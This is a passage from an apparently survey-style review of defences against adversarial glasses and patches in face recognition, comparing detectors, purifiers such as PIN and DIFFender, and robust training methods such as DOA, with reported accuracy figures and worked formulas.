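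Recent work suggests that detectors have a serious weakness against patches they were not trained on. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, pasted ten different adversarial patches onto ordinary photographs (not faces) and trained simple classifiers on the features that standard networks extract from them. When they trained and tested on the same patch, the best classifier was right about 99% of the time. When they trained on one patch and tested on the other nine, the best combination of network and classifier averaged 79.9% on one image collection and 76.9% on the other. Adding camera-like noise to the test images lowered accuracy by another five or six percentage points. Kumar and Agarwal warn that high accuracy on familiar patches can give "a false sense of security".

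Their test is harsh because it trains the detector on one patch, while a company would train on far more. The choice of patch also made a large difference, and a detector trained on the most useful one reached about 85% on the others. The figures combine missed attacks and false alarms in a single accuracy, so they don't show how many honest users such a detector would reject. But the fall from 99% to under 80% is large enough that a near-perfect score on familiar glasses, like the one Xie and colleagues report, is weak evidence of how well a detector would handle a new design.

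### Comparing the suspect with the enrolled face

All these detectors judge the suspect photograph without comparing it with a known picture of the person it is supposed to show. A phone or passport gate already holds such a picture. *Detection of Adversarial Facial Accessory Presentation Attacks Using Local Face Differential* (Peng, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that uses it. The method measures the differences between the suspect face and the reference face region by region, then combines them with weights that adapt to the regions.

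The idea is well suited to detecting impersonation. An impostor's glasses may raise the overall similarity score above the threshold, but they don't change her mouth, jaw or forehead. Those parts still differ from the enrolled face as much as any stranger's would, whereas a genuine user in new glasses differs mainly around the eyes. To pass, an attacker would have to make the whole face match the reference, which is much more than she needs to do to fool the recogniser alone.

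The method needs a reference, so it suits verification better than searching a crowd for faces on a watch list. A watch-list search would have to compare each face with every listed person, and someone trying to evade recognition would wear glasses designed to make her differ from her own entry.

Peng and colleagues classify adversarial accessories as presentation attacks, much as Kilany and Mahfouz classify worn eyeglasses as spoof attacks. UniFAD is based on a similar view. According to Mingsi Wang and colleagues, it clusters the different kinds of attack so that it can learn related ones together. This approach could let an operator extend the presentation attack detection that many face systems already have.

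### Whether refusing is good enough

The best-known objection to detectors comes from the paper that introduced DOA, the training method that pastes rectangles onto images. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) call detection "inherently weaker than robustness", because even a perfect detector doesn't settle what to do about the attacked image. Their examples include both faces and stop signs, and the objection is strongest for stop signs because a car that detects an attack on a sign still has to decide whether to stop.

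The decision is easier at a locked door or on a phone, because the system should refuse an impostor anyway. A perfectly robust recogniser and a perfect detector would both keep her out. Detection is weaker than robust recognition here only if it misses more attacks or turns away more honest users. An honest user who triggers a false alarm can usually enter a passcode, although false alarms at the rates in the table would annoy a lot of people.

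An alarm can also be more useful than a correct "no match". A failed match could come from an impostor or from the owner in bad light, so a phone has to allow several tries. TaintRadar missed 26.6% of the simulated glasses. If each try independently had that chance of going undetected, an impostor with three tries would get past it about 60% of the time. Requiring the passcode after the first alarm would keep the impostor's chance at 26.6%. Real tries with the same glasses are not independent, so the gap would probably be smaller.

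Wu and colleagues' objection does hold when someone is trying to dodge a watch list, because the system then has to identify the person. Rejecting the photograph leads to a name only if a guard responds to the alarm and asks the person to take off the glasses.

### Whether detection is any easier

The argument above depends on the assumption that detecting an attack is easier than recognising the face despite it. Tramèr, a co-author of SentiNet, cast doubt on this in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) by proving that a robust detector can be used to build a robust classifier.

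Suppose a detector accepts a clean image x with its correct label and, for every altered image within distance ε of x, either rejects it or labels it correctly. A classifier built from this detector can withstand attacks up to distance ε/2. Given an attacked image within ε/2 of x, the classifier uses the detector's label if the detector accepts the image. Otherwise, it searches all the images within ε/2 of the attacked one until the detector accepts one, and uses that image's label. The search must succeed, since x itself is in that range. Any image it finds lies within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, so its label is correct.

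One way to check a claim about a detector is to work out how robust a classifier it implies. On a standard set of small images, a detector 90% robust to changes of 8 brightness steps in 255 would imply a classifier 90% robust to changes of 4. The best trained classifier at the time reached about 79%. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. Later tests broke many of these detectors.

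He measured attacks by distance, but the reasoning also applies to eyeglass frames in a fixed position. Suppose a detector accepts a clean face and never accepts a wrong name for that face, whatever pattern fills the frames. Given an attacked photograph, a computer could try every possible pattern in the frame area until the detector accepted one. The search would end because one of those patterns restores the clean face, and the accepted name would be right. The guarantee is not halved, as it is with distance, because changing the frame area twice is equivalent to changing it once.

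No one could run that search, since frames covering 6.5% of a 224 by 224 image contain nearly 10,000 colour values. A fast detector could still be useful where the equivalent classifier is impractical. Tramèr replies that a shortage of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing, and his construction needs no more data than the detector did. On that view, a claim of near-perfect detection against a fully informed attacker deserves as much doubt as a claim of near-perfect robust recognition. The rates in the table don't measure detection against such an attacker, because the attackers in those tests ignored the detector. AmI's 85% rate did not hold when an attacker took AmI into account.

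## The case for removing the attack from the image

Purification is meant to let the system identify the person in an attacked photograph, which a detector can't do. If a program removes the adversarial glasses from the image or makes their pattern harmless, the recogniser may still be able to identify the wearer from the rest of her face. A single purifier could also protect several recognisers, including closed commercial products.

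### What purifiers have achieved on faces

PIN, short for perturbation inactivation, rebuilds every photograph from a limited set of facial patterns, which limits the changes an attack can make. In *Perturbation Inactivation Based Adversarial Defense for Face Recognition*, Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2022) tested it as a preprocessing step for ArcFace, using a simulated sticker on the forehead. The sticker covered about 11% of the image and was trained to make 1,000 people match one target. Without a defence, 74.4% of them matched. With PIN, 2.4% did, or 7.2% when the attacker knew about PIN.

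In this test, a defence succeeds whenever the face stops matching the target. A filter that blurred every face beyond recognition would have scored perfectly, so the result doesn't show that the system could still identify the wearers.

A second test by Ren and colleagues comes closer to showing that. They took 3,000 pairs of photographs of the same person and 3,000 pairs of different people from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), and altered one photograph in each pair. They measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly rejects genuine pairs as often as it wrongly accepts impostor pairs. A single-step attack raised ArcFace's equal error rate from 0.44% to 41.97%, and PIN brought it down to 6.15%. A stronger attack that takes many small steps raised it to 99.71%, and PIN brought it down to 29.77%. But these attacks were digital and made changes all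 over the image, so nobody could wear them.

They also tried PIN in front of commercial face recognition services, using a published set of digital adversarial examples. At a FAR of 0.1%, cleaning the photographs with PIN first raised the share of genuine pairs accepted from 2.9% to 69.0% for Amazon, from 5.4% to 40.3% for Microsoft, from 2.5% to 41.0% for Baidu, and from 3.1% to 43.7% for Face++. PIN needed no extra training for any of them. This is good evidence that one purifier can help many models, but even with PIN, Amazon's service rejected about three in ten genuine pairs, an error rate that would make a border gate useless.

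Kang, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested DIFFender, the purifier that finds a patch and repaints it with a diffusion model, on faces. They compared it with several other purifiers against two patch attacks, using LFW photographs and FaceNet, an open-set recogniser from 2015. GDPA computes both the patch and its position, while RHDE takes realistic stickers, such as cartoons, and searches for the most damaging place to put them.

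| Defence | Correct without attack | Correct under GDPA | Correct under RHDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 56.3% | 42.8% |
| JPEG compression | 44.1% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Local gradients smoothing | 60.9% | 71.9% | 53.5% |
| Segment and Complete | 100% | 77.3% | 43.2% |
| DIFFender | 100% | 81.1% | 60.7% |

The undefended model scores 100% without an attack because the sample contains only photographs it got right. DIFFender did best, even though Kang and colleagues had tuned it on photographs of objects and didn't retune it for faces. It still failed on about four in ten of the photographs with stickers.

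The methods differ just as sharply in the column for unattacked faces. JPEG compression discards fine detail across the whole image and ruined more than half of the clean photographs. Segment and Complete and DIFFender first look for a patch and change only that area, and did no measurable harm. Local gradients smoothing also looks for suspicious areas, but it did a lot of damage because of how it looks for them.

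### Damping the busiest regions

Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, noticed that adversarial patches pack many sharp changes of brightness into a small area. Their method measures how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel and scales the result to a number g between 0 and 1. It divides the image into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels and leaves a block alone if its average g is 0.1 or less. In the remaining blocks it darkens each pixel x:

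new x = x·(1 − λ·g), with λ·g capped at 1

With λ = 2.3, a pixel of brightness 200 where g is 0.3 falls to 200·0.31 = 62, and any pixel where g exceeds about 0.43 turns black.

Naseer and colleagues tested this on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures of objects. The classifier, Inception v3, was right on 75.6% of them. A patch covering 4% of the image cut this to 0.8%. Smoothing restored it to 69.4% but lowered accuracy on clean photographs to 71.1%. A gentler setting of λ = 1.5 kept clean accuracy at 72.7%, but accuracy under attack was only 55.7%. In another test, a patch covering about 10% of the image made the classifier label 1,000 photographs as toasters. After smoothing, it labelled 90.5% of them correctly.

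In the test with the 4% patch, the researchers placed patches along the edges of the image so that they were unlikely to cover the object. Darkening them therefore removed little that the classifier needed. Adversarial glasses, however, sit in the middle of the face. Eyes, eyebrows and lips also have sharp changes of brightness, so the method probably darkens them whether or not there is a patch. That would explain why it reduced FaceNet's accuracy on clean faces to 60.9%.

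A recent method for protecting systems that detect people measures busyness more carefully. Comparing neighbouring pixels can miss a pattern made of large blocks of colour, because most neighbours inside a block are alike. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, therefore compare brightness at several scales with a wavelet transform. It takes each block of four pixels, with a and b in the top row and c and d below, and calculates three differences:

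left and right: ½(b + d − a − c)
top and bottom: ½(c + d − a − b)
diagonal: ½(a + d − b − c)

On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a patch of smooth skin might have values of 0.50, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.53. Its differences are 0.02, 0.01 and 0, and the square root of the sum of their squares is about 0.02. A small checkerboard of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 has differences of 0, 0 and 0.8, which combine to 0.8. The transform then replaces each block with a scaled average and repeats the comparison on the smaller image, which picks up patterns twice as coarse. The method averages neighbouring values, then marks and blurs every area where the result exceeds a threshold at any scale. The threshold is 0.17 at the finest scale and doubles at each step.

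A person far from the camera may be so small that the coarse scales blur her out. The method therefore makes four versions of the image, one unblurred and three blurred at up to one, two and three scales. It runs the detector on all four and merges the results.

An attacker could respond with a low-contrast pattern that stays under the threshold. Zhang and colleagues therefore pair the blurring with an adversarially trained detector, since adversarial training works well against small changes. They prove that if no pixel changes by more than ε, no difference at scale i can exceed 2ⁱ·ε. They then conclude that a pattern with small differences must be a small change to the image, but this is the converse of what they proved and does not follow. A large area of one flat colour may change every pixel it covers by a lot and still have no differences inside it. In theory, then, such a pattern may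 get past both defences.

The method would also need changes before it could protect face recognition. Zhang and colleagues don't worry much about blurring a harmless shirt by mistake, because a detector can find a person without seeing the print. A face recogniser relies more on the texture around the eyes, so blurring that by mistake could do more harm.

### Outlining the patch and covering it

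Segment and Complete, a defence for object detectors, learns what a patch looks like instead of measuring busyness. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, describe its main component as a U-Net, a network that labels every pixel of an image, in this case as "patch" or "not patch". The resulting outline may be ragged or have holes, and any piece left uncovered could still influence the model. A completion step therefore extends the outline to a whole shape before the system blacks it out.

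Kang and colleagues tested Segment and Complete with Inception v3 on 512 ImageNet photographs that the classifier got right. With the defence and no attack, the classifier still got 92.8% of them right. When a computed patch covered 5% of the image, the classifier got none right without the defence, and Segment and Complete restored the correct classification for 84.2%. With a patch covering 15%, it did so for 34.8%.

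On faces it helped against GDPA's computed patches, but its result against RHDE's realistic stickers, 43.2%, was almost the same as with no defence. This is probably because a cartoon sticker looks like an ordinary object, so a network trained to recognise computed patterns doesn't outline it. Kumar and Agarwal found the same weakness in detectors trained on a single patch.

Jujutsu is designed to find the patch by its influence on the model's answer rather than by its appearance. It computes a saliency map, which shows how strongly each part of the image affects that answer, and searches the most influential parts. It then fills in the patch area with a generative adversarial network, an image generator trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its pictures from real ones. The generator works from the undamaged pixels around the patch, so the recogniser gets a complete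 picture instead of one with a blacked-out area. According to Mingsi Wang and colleagues, this improved accuracy under attack and reduced false alarms on clean images.

Locating a patch by its influence is difficult because every photograph has a most influential region. Naseer and colleagues tested digital watermarking, an earlier defence that also relied on saliency maps. It reduced Inception v3's accuracy on clean photographs from 75.6% to 52.8%, because in a clean photograph the map highlights the object itself. A face recogniser would pose the same problem around the eyes, which TaintRadar's designers found that VGG-Face relies on most even when there is no attack. Jujutsu has to distinguish adversarial glasses from eyes that are influential without an attack.

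### Keeping only the harmless part of a change

PIN forces every photograph into an estimate of what Ren and colleagues call the "immune space", the set of changes a face recogniser tolerates, without looking for a patch. They began by adding random noise of equal strength to the bottom, middle or top of a face and measuring how much ArcFace's similarity scores changed. Noise at the top changed them least. They tried only two pairs of photographs, but the result suggested that a recogniser tolerates some kinds of change better than others.

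The estimate builds on principal component analysis, which describes each face as an average face plus a weighted sum of standard patterns that it has learned from many photographs. Rebuilding a photograph x from the chosen patterns gives

x′ = m + B·Bᵀ·(x − m)

where m is the average face and the columns of B are the patterns. Consider an image of two pixels with an average of (100, 100) and a single pattern that raises or lowers both pixels together. A clean photograph of (120, 118) differs from the average by 20 and 18. The pattern can express only the shared part, which is 19, so the rebuilt image is (119, 119). Suppose an attacker raises the first pixel by 10 and lowers the second by 10, which gives (130, 108). The differences are now 30 and 8, their shared part is still 19, and the rebuilt image is again (119, 119). The attack has vanished. An attacker who raised both pixels by 10 would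 get the whole change through.

Rebuilding a face from more patterns restores more detail, but also more of the attack. With 200 patterns, the equal error rate on LFW was 22.9% under the strong attack, but the rebuilt faces lost so much detail that it was 9.1% even on clean photographs. With 2,000 patterns, it was 0.5% on clean photographs but 93.5% under attack. PIN gives a better tradeoff by choosing a different set of patterns for each photograph. A network takes the photograph and gives each of 2,500 patterns a probability of inclusion. In training, the network receives a photograph with random noise added. Its reward increases as the rebuilt image gets closer to the clean original and decreases with every pattern used. PIN's equal error rate was 1.95% on clean photographs and 29.8% under attack.

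PIN's training uses random noise and no adversarial examples, so Ren and colleagues argue that it can't overfit to a particular attack as adversarial training can. They compare PIN to inactivating a virus instead of waiting for people to evolve immunity. Their results partly support the claim. On the adversarial examples they used for the commercial services, adversarial training raised ArcFace's TAR at a FAR of 0.1% from 0.5% to 1.5%, while PIN raised it to 28.5%. The forehead sticker succeeded 6.6% of the time against another adversarially trained model and 2.4% of the time against PIN.

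But the model in the first comparison was trained on faint changes across the whole image and then tested on a different attack. The result shows that this kind of adversarial training generalises badly, and leaves open how PIN compares with a model trained on patches, such as DOA.

PIN also depends on the photographs that supplied its patterns. On clean photographs from MegaFace, another collection of faces, its equal error rate was 3.8% with patterns from MegaFace and 10.4% with patterns from LFW, compared with 1.3% for ArcFace alone. When PIN used the LFW patterns on a collection that includes faces in profile, the rate was 20.3%, compared with 3.3% without PIN. A method that avoids overfitting to attacks can still overfit to one kind of photograph, which is a problem for a camera that sees people from the side.

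### Repainting with a diffusion model

DiffPure, an earlier purifier, adds random noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it, which is meant to remove the adversarial perturbation too. Kang and colleagues found that this doesn't work well against patches. A little noise leaves the patch in place, but enough noise to destroy the patch also destroys the structure of the image.

Kang and colleagues found that when they added about half of the maximum noise to an image, the diffusion model restored the ordinary parts well but restored the patch differently each time. If two denoised versions of a face have brightnesses of 141 and 143 on the cheek and 90 and 170 on the patch, the differences are 2 and 80, and a threshold of 20 picks out the patch. The researchers suggest that this happens because the model was trained on real images, which seldom contain anything as intricate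 as a computed patch or as out of place as a sticker.

DIFFender uses this to find the patch and then repaints it:

1. It adds noise to the photograph and denoises it twice in a single step each time, once with a text prompt such as "adversarial" and once with no text.
2. It subtracts one result from the other, repeats this three times and averages the differences.
3. It marks the areas where the average exceeds a threshold, then smooths and slightly enlarges them so that no edge of the patch remains.
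4. It gives the photograph and the marked area to the same diffusion model, which repaints that area over many steps with a prompt such as "clean".

Prompts in plain English worked fairly well, but Kang and colleagues improved them by replacing the words with 16 adjustable lists of numbers. They tuned these on only eight attacked images, all made with the same attack, to mark the right area and produce a repainted image close to the clean one.

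With Inception v3 on the same 512 ImageNet photographs, DIFFender raised accuracy from 0% to 88.3% under the computed patch it had trained on, and from 8.2% to 71.9% under another. In both cases the attacker took the defence into account. Accuracy without an attack was 91.4%. The prompts also worked with two classifiers not used in the tuning. Under the first attack, accuracy rose from 0% to 83.2% with one and from 1.2% to 88.3% with the other.

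Larger patches are harder to repair. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2024) extended the work in *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* and report accuracy falling from 88.3% for a patch covering 5% of the image to 70.5% for 10% and 56.6% for 15%. Sharif and colleagues' larger glasses covered 10%. The extended version also handles infrared images after learning from ten examples.

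Newer work tries to tie the repaired image more closely to the evidence in the photograph. Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, start from a formula f for how the attack changed the image. For a patch, this is the familiar rule that the patch replaces whatever is under it. Their method searches for the clean image x and the patch together, by making this sum as small as possible:

‖D(x + noise) − x‖² + λ₁·(size of the patch) + λ₂·‖photograph − f(x, patch)‖²

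D is a diffusion model that removes noise. The term with D is small when x looks like a natural image, and the λ₁ term discourages the method from attributing more of the picture to the attack than necessary. The λ₂ term is small when putting the patch back onto x reproduces the photograph, which keeps x close to the original wherever the patch doesn't cover it. Changing f lets the same search handle blur and distortion, which the researchers call "non-additive" because they don't add faint noise to the pixels.

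Nan and colleagues tested this on images of 32 by 32 pixels, with a 7 by 7 pixel patch in the centre. On traffic signs, accuracy under attack was 13.7% without a defence, 19.9% with adversarial training, 46.3% with DiffPure and 74.2% with NAPPure. On everyday objects, NAPPure's 76.8% was hardly better than the 76.4% for adversarial training. In these tests, the defender knew which kind of attack to expect. A version that allowed for four kinds at once reached 57.2% on the traffic signs. Recognising one of 43 types of sign is much easier than telling thousands of faces apart, so the method still needs to be tested on faces.

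### Whether it is still the same face

Stable Diffusion, the image generator that DIFFender uses for repainting, can paint a convincing pair of eyes where the glasses were, but those eyes are invented. They depend only on the visible part of the photograph and on chance, so they add no evidence about who the person is. At best, repainting removes something misleading and gives the recogniser the kind of complete face it was trained on.

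Replacing the eyes may be enough to stop an impostor, since invented eyes are unlikely to resemble her victim's. Whether it stops someone dodging a watch list depends on how well the recogniser can identify her from her nose, mouth and jaw. Honest users in unusual glasses have the most to lose. If the purifier mistakes the glasses for an attack, it replaces the user's real eyes with invented ones, and the system may reject her or, in a large gallery, match her to a stranger.

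The FaceNet results are only an indirect test of this. When DIFFender failed on 39.3% of the photographs with stickers, it may have missed the sticker, or found it and painted the wrong face. A direct test would be to repaint the eyes in unattacked photographs and measure how far similarity falls between them and other photographs of the same person.

Kang and colleagues measured how much the repainting contributes on ImageNet. Under the first attack, accuracy was 84.0% when they set the marked area to zero and 88.3% when they repainted it. Without an attack, the figures were 86.3% and 91.4%. Most of the protection therefore came from finding the patch. If the same holds for faces, an operator could blank out the area instead of inventing facial detail, perhaps with a recogniser trained to handle partly covered faces, as in RADAP.

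PIN has a milder form of the problem, but the problem affects everybody because PIN rebuilds every photograph. At its equal error rate of 1.95% on clean LFW photographs, PIN would wrongly reject 195 of 10,000 honest users, compared with 44 for ArcFace alone. Real systems use different thresholds, so their numbers would differ. But if only a handful of those 10,000 people are attackers, 151 extra rejections are a lot to accept to stop them.

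### How long people have to wait

Some purifiers add too little delay for anyone at a passport gate to notice. On a consumer graphics card, the person detector that Zhang and colleagues protected took 22.5 milliseconds per image without their method, 23.3 with a single blurred version and 56.8 with all four versions. PIN should also be quick, since it needs only one pass through its selection network and one rebuilding step.

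Diffusion models are slower because they denoise an image over many steps. DIFFender limits this by locating the patch with single denoising steps and repainting only if it finds one. Wei, Kang and colleagues argue that this makes it practical, since few real images are attacked. If locating takes 0.2 seconds, repainting takes 5 seconds and DIFFender flags 1% of travellers, the average delay is 0.2 + 0.01·5 = 0.25 seconds. But each flagged traveller waits 5.2 seconds, and nearly all of them will be honest if attacks are rare.

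NAPPure runs 500 rounds of its search on every image, attacked or not, and each round uses the diffusion model. Its test images had 1,024 pixels, while a face crop of 112 by 112 has 12,544. A camera searching a moving crowd would need a much faster version.

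## The case for training a more robust model

Detectors and purifiers leave the recogniser as easy to fool as before, so a patch that gets past them can still work. This is why Jiakai Wang and colleagues see improving the model as the fundamental solution, at least in theory. If a model could recognise a person wearing adversarial glasses, the system would not have to detect the glasses or repaint the eyes. The model could also identify someone trying to evade a watch list, which a detector cannot do.

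A filter in front of a model is also vulnerable to attackers who know about it, because they can study it separately and get around it. Training a more robust model puts the defence in the model's weights, so a white-box attack on the model is already an attack on the defence. Tong and colleagues chose adversarial training as their representative defence for face recognition partly because adaptive attacks had defeated many other defences but not this one.

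### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss on photographs as they are. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst altered version of each photograph that an attacker could make. Wu and colleagues write the objective as

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the weights of the model f, x is a photograph, y the correct name and δ the attacker's change. E is the average over the training photographs. The limit ‖δ‖ ≤ ε usually means that no pixel value may change by more than ε brightness steps. The inner max is a search for the change that does the most damage to the current model, and the outer min is a search for weights that keep that damage small.

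Suppose one set of weights gives a loss of 0.1 on a clean photograph and 3.0 on its worst altered version, while another gives 0.3 and 0.8. Ordinary training would select the first set and adversarial training the second. The second set assigns the correct name a probability of 74% on the clean photograph, down from 90% with the first, but 45% under attack, up from 5%. The objective of adversarial training can therefore cause some loss of accuracy on clean photographs.

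Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues made the standard method in 2018. It works as follows:

1. Calculate how each pixel value affects the loss.
2. Move every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull back any value that has moved more than ε from the original.
4. Repeat these steps several times, then update the weights to lower the loss on the altered photograph.

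With seven repetitions, each weight update needs about eight forward-backward passes through the network instead of one, so training takes roughly eight times as long.

### Robust to the wrong attack

Wu and colleagues tested whether this kind of training protects a face recogniser against adversarial glasses. They retrained the last layers of the VGG-Face network to recognise ten celebrities, using 300 to 500 photographs of each. The retrained network correctly identified the person in 98.9% of the test photographs. They then simulated a white-box dodging attack with the frames that Sharif and colleagues had used.

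They trained several robust versions of the network. Some used PGD with a limit of 4 or 8 brightness steps out of 255. Training with a limit of 16 made no progress, so they also tried a curriculum that starts with a limit of 4 and doubles it each time the model adapts. Others used randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to a photograph 1,000 times and returns the model's most frequent answer.

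None of the three defences, adversarial training, curriculum training and randomised smoothing, worked well against the adversarial glasses. The best adversarially trained model, which used a perturbation limit of 8, was right less than 40% of the time under strong attack and on fewer than 70% of clean photographs. Curriculum training kept more of the clean accuracy but was far less robust. Randomised smoothing was right less than 20% of the time even under fairly weak attacks, and often close to 0% of the time under strong ones.

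The same methods did much better against the attacks they were built for. When PGD changed every pixel by up to 8 steps, the undefended model got nothing right, while a curriculum-trained model reached 73.6% accuracy. Randomised smoothing is meant for attacks that limit the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of its squares) instead of the change to each pixel. At the largest size tested, accuracy was 83.0% with smoothing and 3.2% for the undefended model.

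Wu and colleagues considered two explanations for why training on whole-image attacks failed against adversarial glasses. Whole-image attacks might be too hard for a model to learn to resist, or they might be too different from the glasses attack. The trained models resisted whole-image attacks well, which counts against the first explanation, so Wu and colleagues settled on the second.

Faint changes across a whole image and glasses that cover part of the face need different training, even when the total change is about the same. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image by 8 brightness steps adds up to about 1.2 million steps. Glasses that cover 6.5% of the image contain about 9,800 values, and changing each by half the brightness range adds up to about 1.25 million. A model trained on the first kind of change learns to ignore faint patterns anywhere in the image, but it is never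 trained on faces with a part replaced.

### Training on rectangles

Stickers on a stop sign and printed glasses look nothing alike, but both cover part of the object, and both have to stay fairly small to avoid suspicion. Wu and colleagues therefore replaced the faint change in the inner part of the objective with a rectangle of fixed size, which the attacker can place anywhere and fill with almost any pattern. They call the resulting training method Defense against Occlusion Attacks, or DOA. For each training photograph, it does the following:

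1. It slides a plain grey rectangle across the photograph, five pixels at a time, and records the model's loss at each position.
2. It keeps the position where the loss is highest.
3. It uses PGD to change the colours inside the rectangle, for 30 or 50 steps, so as to raise the loss further.
4. It updates the weights so that the model gives the correct name for the altered photograph.

Searching for the position with a grey rectangle saves a great deal of work because the method then runs PGD at only one position. The search is still slow, since a 100 by 50 pixel rectangle has nearly 900 positions to try in a 224 by 224 image, and each needs a pass through the network. A faster version first calculates how strongly the loss depends on each pixel, then tries only the 30 positions where that dependence is greatest.

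The attack used in training is designed to cause any wrong answer, so the defender doesn't have to guess whom an impostor will imitate. In the examples that Wu and colleagues show, the search placed the rectangle over the eyes or the upper lip. Training on such images probably teaches the model to use the parts of the face that are still visible.

DOA was far more accurate under the glasses attack than either earlier method. Tong and colleagues, two of whom had helped to develop DOA, later reported the improvement as 80%, but found that DOA usually failed against patterned face masks. Rectangles of 100 by 50 and 70 by 70 pixels, each covering about 10% of the image, worked about equally well with enough PGD steps. The faster search gave slightly worse results than the full one.

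The researchers tested classifiers on 40 photographs of stop signs with simulated stickers. After 1,000 attack steps, the undefended classifier was right 25% of the time, compared with 42.5% for the best curriculum-trained model, 62.5% for randomised smoothing and 90.5% for DOA.

They also attacked the face recogniser with patches of different sizes, placed at random and designed to make it identify anyone as one chosen person. The table shows the percentage of photographs each model identified correctly.

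| Model | No patch | 5% of image | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.3 | 80.7 | 41.2 | 19.4 | 9.8 | 5.8 |
| Curriculum training, whole image | 94.2 | 48.3 | 34.4 | 28.9 | 23.5 | 19.0 |
| Randomised smoothing | 98.8 | 62.0 | 36.3 | 33.8 | 24.7 | 16.0 |
| DOA, 100 by 50 rectangle | 99.3 | 98.7 | 97.8 | 97.2 | 81.2 | 24.2 |
| DOA, 70 by 70 rectangle | 99.4 | 98.4 | 97.3 | 96.5 | 63.2 | 44.1 |

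DOA protected against patches up to twice the size of the rectangles it was trained on, but its protection collapsed at 25%. Against the smallest patches, both older methods did worse than no defence, so training on the wrong attack can make a model more vulnerable.

Conversely, when PGD changed every pixel by up to 4 steps, the model trained on 100 by 50 rectangles was right 1.1% of the time, compared with 1.7% for the undefended model and 83.8% for curriculum training. Wu and colleagues regard such attacks as outside DOA's purpose, since an attacker in front of a camera can't alter the whole scene without drawing attention. That is reasonable for a door camera, but less so for a bank that accepts uploaded photographs.

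All these attacks were simulated, and the recogniser had only ten people to choose from. Identifying someone with a fifth of their face covered is much easier among ten people than among thousands. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of attack in training matters, but weaker evidence that DOA would protect a real face recognition system.

### Faces the model has never seen

A phone has to recognise people who were not in its training data, and robustness may not carry over to them. Shao, Perera and colleagues (2022), in *Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning*, studied this problem with small photographs of objects. They trained a classifier on six kinds of object and tested whether it could tell when a photograph showed something else. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, it scored 83.7 on clean photographs and 46.0 under attack. They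 report that defences trained on known classes generalise poorly to unknown ones. Their own method raised the score under attack to 73.7.

*Robust Face Verification via Disentangled Representations* (Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath, 2020) describes a model that decides whether two photographs show the same person by the distance between their embeddings. Because the model has no fixed list of names, the attacks used in training can't target a wrong name. Instead, they are designed to push the embeddings of two photographs of one person apart, or to pull the embeddings of photographs of two people together.

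They noticed a problem with training on ordinary pairs. If Ana faces left and Ben faces right, the model can tell them apart by their pose, even with a patch over Ben's eyes, and learns little about faces. They therefore used an image generator that separates a person's identity from everything else in the picture, such as pose and hair. Each training example has four images:

- x, a real photograph of Ana
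- y, the generator's copy of x
- t, a real photograph of Ben
- u, a generated picture of Ana with Ben's pose and hair

The training loss, where F gives the embedding of an image, is

‖F(x) − F(y)‖² + max(10 − ‖F(t) − F(u)‖², 0)

The first term is small when the two pictures of Ana have similar embeddings. The second is zero when Ben's embedding is far enough from Ana's. If the squared distance is 2 between Ana's two pictures and 6 between Ana and Ben, the loss is 2 + 4 = 6. An attack that puts patches on x and t might change these distances to 5 and 1, which raises the loss to 5 + 9 = 14. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce it. Because t and u share the same pose and hair, the model has to tell Ben from Ana by their faces.

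This also means a simpler attack is enough for training. Arvinte and colleagues put the patch at a random position in each training step and used PGD only to optimise its contents, which avoids DOA's search. They tested the model on 27 people who were not in its training data. The scores below give the probability that a randomly chosen genuine pair is a closer match than a randomly chosen impostor pair, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The attackers had full access to the model and tried to impersonate someone.

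| Training | No attack | Glasses (2.6% of image) | Square patch (2.5%) | Eye patch (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated partners, no attacks in training | 0.977 | 0.590 | 0.695 | 0.657 |
| Real pairs, patches at random positions | 0.886 | 0.704 | 0.700 | 0.571 |
| DOA | 0.967 | 0.843 | 0.831 | 0.879 |
| Generated partners, patches at random positions | 0.978 | 0.868 | 0.850 | 0.893 |

Including attacks in training made a large difference to robustness without reducing clean accuracy. Random attack positions worked only with the generated partners. With real pairs, the model soon overfitted and did worse on new people as training continued.

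The advantage over DOA is small. Part of the performance came from averaging the results for each photograph and its mirror image, and from choosing a clear reference photograph of the person. Without these two aids, which DOA also had in the comparison, the score against glasses was 0.773.

Dodging was a much bigger problem. At a threshold with a 5% false positive rate, the method caught 25.2% of attempts to evade recognition, and DOA caught 19.8%. Arvinte and colleagues suggest that dodging is easier because the attacker does not have to resemble a particular person. These low rates weaken one of the main arguments for a robust model, that it can still identify someone hiding from a watch list. The glasses in this test were also less than half the size, relative to the image, of those Sharif and colleagues wore.

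### Training the filter

Adversarial training can also strengthen a component other than the recogniser. *Artificial Immune System of Secure Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends PIN, the purifier that rebuilds each photograph from a limited set of facial patterns. The new method changes the image and leaves the recogniser fixed, so it belongs with PIN on the data side, although Mingsi Wang and colleagues list it under adversarial training.

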